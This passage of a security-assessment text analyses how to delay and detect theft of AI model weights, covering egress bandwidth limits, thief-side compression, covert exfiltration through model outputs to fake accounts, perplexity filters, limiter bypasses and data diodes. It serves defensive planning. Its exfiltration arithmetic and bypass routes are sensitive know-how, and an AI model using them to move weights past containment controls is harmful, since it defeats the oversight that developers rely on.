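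| Trials, all detected | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a sensor misses none of 30 test attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss probability is 9.5%. One miss raises the limit to about 15%. A small number of failures is also inconclusive. If a sensor misses all five attacks in a test, its true detection probability could still be as high as 45% at the same confidence level.

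This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real attack. Thirty repeats of one technique on a weekday morning show only that the sensor catches that technique on weekday mornings. They would not have revealed the problem at Hugging Face. Trials should therefore run from the attacker's action to the responder's first step, at times the staff don't know in advance. AI agents could make hundreds of trials practical, but runs by the same model may resemble each other, so 300 runs may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent trials. Some safeguards can't be tested this way at all, as Duggan and Scharmer argued about procedures against insiders.

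The choice of techniques to test is the harder limit. Suppose there are 300 ways to get past a barrier and the sensor misses just one. If a tester tries 30 of them at random, the sensor has a 90% chance of detecting all 30. An attacker who knows the missed technique goes undetected every time. A perfect score is evidence about attackers who choose techniques at random, which may be a fair model of an opportunistic criminal. Against a state group that has studied the product, it shows only that the sensor detects those 30 techniques.

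### Whether to use probabilities at all

Some analysts conclude that probabilities don't belong in this kind of assessment. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that methods designed for equipment failures do not carry over to attackers who gather information before they act. An attacker may know more than the defender's experts, so even well-calibrated expert probabilities can be a poor guide to what will happen.

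Suppose an attacker can choose among ten techniques, and experts correctly judge that the sensor has a 0.9 chance of recognizing each, independently. An attacker who picks one at random is caught 90% of the time. An attacker who can rehearse all ten on a copy of the product is caught only if the sensor recognizes every one, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The detection probability to enter for the second attacker is therefore 0.35, even though the experts' estimate of 0.9 for each technique is correct.

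A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar view in 2011 about security at nuclear weapons sites. It saw no sound basis for listing the strategies a creative attacker might use or for assigning them probabilities, and it advised against relying on more precise risk figures.

DePoy and colleagues also observe that an attack is a deliberate act by a thinking person, not a random event. They avoid part of the problem by assuming that the attack takes place and that the attacker takes the easiest route. Adversary timeline analysis makes the same assumptions, so it doesn't need the probability that someone attacks or picks a given path. The objection still applies to the detection probabilities, because they depend on the technique the attacker chooses at each barrier.

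The usual defence of rough numbers is that they are good enough for comparing options. DePoy and colleagues report that experts also give far more accurate answers when they compare two or more options than when they judge one in isolation. Suppose the owner of the five-barrier network can afford only one of two improvements. The first cuts the response time to 140 minutes, so that the weight-store alarm comes in time. The second gives the gateway alarm its own connection to the responders, so that it works even if the attacker stops the shared log server. The table shows timely detection for each option.

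| Detection at each barrier while the logs work (p) | No attacker can stop the logs: faster response | No attacker can stop the logs: separate gateway alarm | Half of attackers can stop the logs: faster response | Half of attackers can stop the logs: separate gateway alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

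The faster response is better in every row if the logs are safe, and the separate alarm is better in every row if half of attackers can stop the logs. The owner therefore doesn't need to know p to choose, but does need to know how the alarms depend on each other. An engineer can investigate this by tracing which servers and accounts each alarm relies on, which is easier than predicting which technique an attacker will choose.

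This defence doesn't justify claiming that a network is secure. At a detection probability of 0.05, even the better option leaves more than four attackers in five undetected until it is too late. The critics are right about such claims unless the figure is based on the attacker the owner fears most and on recently tested detection. Without such tests, an assessor should assume a detection probability of zero at all three barriers for a state group that has rehearsed against the same products.

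## Finding delay that a compromise does not remove

Copying the files out was the only step in the five-barrier network that kept its full delay against every exploit, stolen login and insider, because an attacker can't send a file before reaching it. Controlling the servers also doesn't let the attacker speed up the transfer if something else limits it, such as a slow outbound link.

An assessor can look for other delays with the same two properties, but few barriers have such delays. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't help once an attacker controls the servers that run the model, because those servers have to decrypt the weights to use them. Approval by another person through a separate system survives a compromise, but it may add only seconds of delay.

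### How long the file takes to leave

The shortest possible copying time is

transfer time = file size / permitted rate

where the permitted rate is the most data that all the exits together can carry out per second. The example network's terabyte takes about two hours at 1.1 Gbit/s. An outbound data limit is a cap, enforced by hardware, on how fast data can leave a protected network. With a limit of 10 Mbit/s, the same terabyte takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

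The next table assumes the example network's response time of three hours.

| Permitted rate | Time to send 1 TB | Latest alarm that leaves three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Gbit/s | 2 hours | None after copying starts |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 19 hours into the copying |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 9.1 days into the copying |

In the original network, an alert on unusual reading of the weight files came an hour too late. Any transfer rate limit below about 740 Mbit/s makes the alert early enough. The insider with normal access to the weight store now faces more than nine days of delay instead of two hours.

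The assessor can also defend this number more easily than the others because it comes from a division rather than an expert's guess. An attacker can go slower than the limit but not faster, so the transfer time needs no standard deviation on the short side.

### From a blog post to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such limits in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He pointed out that most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small, whereas model weights are very large. A developer might therefore be able to cap the total data leaving its servers so tightly that even an attacker who controlled all of them could not get the weights out.

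That works only if the model's useful output is small compared with its weights. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights, but at 1 bit per token they would be as large as the weights. In a small experiment, his colleague Fabien Roger compressed model outputs to less than 1 bit per token, but getting below 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures.

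Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that limiting uploads would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that it is at least a useful line of defence.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves a weight enclave, so that the weights can't be stolen "even if attempts go undetected". The requirement assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where that isn't true. Each developer would choose its own rate, and the draft lists the right threshold as an open question. To save bandwidth, a developer could strip out the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or send out only high-level experiment plans for weaker models to carry out.

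Without detection, however, a cap only postpones the theft unless the transfer takes longer than the weights stay valuable. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives two years as an example of how long it could take newer models to make a stolen one unimportant. Making a one-terabyte transfer last two years requires a limit of about 0.13 Mbit/s, roughly the rate of an MP3 music stream.

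Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 to help protect Claude Opus 4. It said its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft, and that it expected rates to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. The announcement gave no rate, so outsiders can't calculate a transfer time.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put bandwidth limits first in a list of ten controls and said they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The protections did not cover state attackers with new chains of zero-days, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the next report kept the bandwidth limits and the exclusion of state attackers. Anthropic redacted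 caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so an outside assessor can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known gap.

### How far a thief can shrink the file

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by a factor of up to 4, but they can't go much further because the compressed model has to work straight away. A thief can compress the model further and accept a file that doesn't work until it has had more training. The thief can do that training at home afterwards, so it doesn't delay the theft.

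In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this freedom helps. They split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns, so the file mostly stores entry numbers. They repeated this on the remaining errors, then retrained the model briefly. They report compression of 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs, and suggest that 160 times may be possible for a larger model.

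| Compression | Time to send 1 TB at 10 Mbit/s | Longer than a three-hour response? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 days | Yes |
| 16 times | 13.9 hours | Yes |
| 100 times | 2.2 hours | No |
| 160 times | 1.4 hours | No |

The evidence is much better for the lower compression factors. Brown and colleagues tested two small open models from the Qwen2 family. Cutting storage for the model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a factor of about 14, lowered its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, a factor of about 28, the score fell to 48.4%. The model with 7 billion weights lost more, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at a factor of about 11, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining.

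The figure of 160 is for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. It is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, because Brown and colleagues did not run full performance tests on that model. They found that larger models were easier to compress by this measure. Nobody has shown that a leading model still works after 100-fold compression, but an assessor who is concerned about a state attacker should use 100 as the cautious value.

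The compression factors of 16 and 100 assume that each weight starts at 16 bits. If the terabyte file already stores each weight in 4 bits, the thief can shrink it only 4 or 25 times, and the transfer at 10 Mbit/s takes 2.3 days or 8.9 hours. The assessor should therefore start from the number of weights, not the file size.

For a response time T, the limit has to satisfy

permitted rate < file size / (compression × T)

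If the full terabyte compresses 100-fold and the response takes three hours, the rate limit has to be below 7.4 Mbit/s. Halving the response time would allow twice the rate.

Compressing the weights also takes work on the victim's servers, which someone might notice. Brown and colleagues left this out of their estimates and note that a thief could process and send the weights in chunks. Without a measured time for this work, the assessor should count no delay from it. Training a model to resist compression added 3 to 10% to the compressed size, which would lengthen the 13.9 hours by at most 1.4 hours.

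### Leaving room for ordinary traffic

A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. Rinberg and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte. A limit just high enough for that text would also let the model out in a day.

One proposal is to compress the text before it leaves the servers. A small language model on both sides of the exit predicts each next word, so the servers need to send only the information that corrects its predictions. This shrinks the text of real chatbot conversations about 5 times, or about 10 times if the developer adapts the small model to the topic. On maths and coding answers, asking the large model to rewrite its answer more briefly roughly doubles the compression, to about 20 or 30 times in all.

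The thief and the developer then both compress their data. The table assumes a terabyte of text a day, a terabyte of weights stored at 16 bits each, and a thief who uses all of the outbound capacity.

| Developer's compression of the text | Thief doesn't compress | Thief compresses 16 times | Thief compresses 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 10 times | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
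| 20 times | 20 days | 30 hours | 4.8 hours |

In practice, a thief can't use all of the exit's capacity for long, because customers would stop getting answers. One reader raised this objection, and Rinberg agreed that the time can be scaled up, so a thief who can take only a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long. But the extra delay depends on someone noticing the missing answers, whereas the times in the table hold even if nobody is watching.

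Because traffic comes in peaks, some limiters allow short bursts above the normal rate while still capping the day's total. The assessor has to check the size of the permitted burst. A one-terabyte model compressed by a factor of 100 is 10 gigabytes, and a burst allowance of that size would let all of it out at once.

Splitting the traffic among ten data centres, each with a tenth of the limit, means a thief inside only one of them needs ten times as long. A thief inside all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, so the split adds no delay. The permitted rate in the formula is therefore the sum of the rates permitted at every site the attacker might control.

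### An attacker who waits

A patient thief who uses only 1% of a 10 Mbit/s exit limit needs two and a half years to send out an uncompressed terabyte. With 100-fold compression, it takes 9.3 days, as long as sending it uncompressed at the full rate. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days, which is longer.

Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who hides pieces of the weights inside the model's normal answers and collects them through fake customer accounts. The number of days is

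(model size / compression) / (data per account per day × number of accounts × hidden share)

They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each (3.6 terabytes), 32-fold compression, 200,000 accounts, and a thief who can use a tenth of each answer. The times below follow from their formula.

| What each account receives per day | No compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
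| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compression raises the text-only thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.2% to 83%. Brown and colleagues assumed that detection rate, and at 5% a day the 188-day theft would almost certainly fail. The voice and video rows matter more for a timeline, because these services need so much bandwidth that any limit they could work under leaves little delay. A developer could produce images and video on separate servers, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text.

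Another defense is to shrink the traffic that can carry hidden data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed checking whether outgoing text looks like something the model would write. If only 1 gigabyte a day gets past the check, stealing 2 terabytes would take 2,000 days, or 20 days with 100-fold compression. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) develops a stricter check that puts an upper limit on how much data a thief could hide in normal answers.

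Greenblatt also suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found an easy way to undo a similar scheme for a single layer of a small model, though rebuilding the whole model was much harder. An assessor should not count on rearranging the weights for delay.

### Ways around the limit

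If the limit is a router setting, an attacker with an administrator's login can raise it, cutting the time from 9.3 days back to two hours. The assessor should list the limiter among the things an attacker might remove, next to the exploits and accounts. The assessor should also find out who can change the rate and whether they can do it remotely.

Redwood Research proposes a physical limit, an outgoing cable that can't carry data faster than the limit allows. Several unconnected devices would also count the data on the cable, some of them made by different manufacturing processes so that one hidden flaw can't defeat them all. Rinberg adds that a limiter is simple enough to check thoroughly, since it should need fewer than 200 lines of code. Testing a limiter is also more conclusive than testing an alarm, because engineers can send out a dummy file as fast as they can and time it.

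The test has to cover every exit, because a forgotten backup link or remote maintenance connection can carry the weights at full speed even if the main cable is limited. Even the timing of messages can carry a little data.

An insider with a portable drive avoids the cable. At a gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte to the drive takes 17 minutes, and compression shortens that. Greenblatt would give the building a single entrance, search and scan everyone who leaves, and have staff work in groups of five who watch each other. He accepts that a storage device without metal might still get through.

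The SL5 draft makes encrypted drives a normal part of the work for transfers that exceed the limit. Two-person approval for removing media helps, and so does encryption if nobody who handles the drive can get the key. On this route the assessor is again dealing with doors, searches and guards, and can credit delay based on physical tests.

The limit doesn't stop an attacker who controls the servers from using the model without stealing it. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than theft, and hard to keep up without being discovered.

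### Cutting the connection automatically

The owner can shorten the response instead of lengthening the delay. Suppose a device at the exit closes the connection one minute after an alarm, without waiting for a person. At 1.1 Gbit/s, the thief sends about 8 gigabytes in that minute, less than 1% of a terabyte of uncompressed weights. The original network would then withstand even the insider at the weight store.

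Closing the exit also stops the transfer however the attacker got in, so defenders can do it without the kind of diagnosis that slowed Microsoft in 2023. The exit has to stay closed until they have found and removed the attacker, or the copying will resume.

The cut-off only works after an alarm. If the alarm catches a quarter of thieves, a one-minute response stops a quarter of them. Compression also makes a fast response matter less, since a thief who has shrunk the terabyte to 10 gigabytes needs only 73 seconds to send it at 1.1 Gbit/s. If the alarm took 30 seconds to trigger, a cut-off one minute later would come after the transfer had finished.

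When a rule closes the exit without human review, each false alarm interrupts the service. If the rule examines 1,000 large transfers a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it closes the exit about once a day. At half an hour per closure, the service is down about 2% of the time. Staff under pressure to keep the service running will probably raise the threshold, and an attacker can encourage this by setting off false alarms on purpose. Duplicate equipment can reduce outages from hardware that blocks all traffic when it fails, but the SL5 draft leaves open how to arrange this for its encryptors.

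An outbound data limit makes automatic closure less necessary, because the staff have time to check the alarm. The device could slow the connection instead of closing it. Suppose the exit runs at 10 Mbit/s, the thief has compressed the weights 100 times, and an alarm comes after half an hour. The thief then needs another 1.7 hours, which is less than the three-hour response time. If the device cuts the rate to a tenth, the thief needs another 17 hours. A false alarm would slow customers' answers for a while but not stop them.

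### One-way links

A data diode is a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. If it points into the building, the outbound rate on that link is zero, so attackers can't get the weights out through it, even if they compress them. They can't reverse the direction through software, because the hardware fixes it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building whole facilities around such links, to run trained models under threat from the most capable states. The design also divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses formal methods, mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it now says developers could build these SL5 facilities with proven technologies.

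The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a public chatbot or a research team that changes its models every day.

A facility that answers questions from outside must still send the answers out. An outward-pointing data diode stops an attacker from sending commands back through that link, but a program the attacker planted earlier could still send weights out through it. The link therefore needs its own limit, and the assessor should apply the same formula to it as to any other exit.

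Restricting who can use the facility makes a very low limit on outgoing data practical. If 1,000 emergency staff each receive 10 pages of text a day, the total is about 30 megabytes. With a limit of 60 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 167 days to send out a terabyte of weights, even after compressing them to a hundredth of their size.
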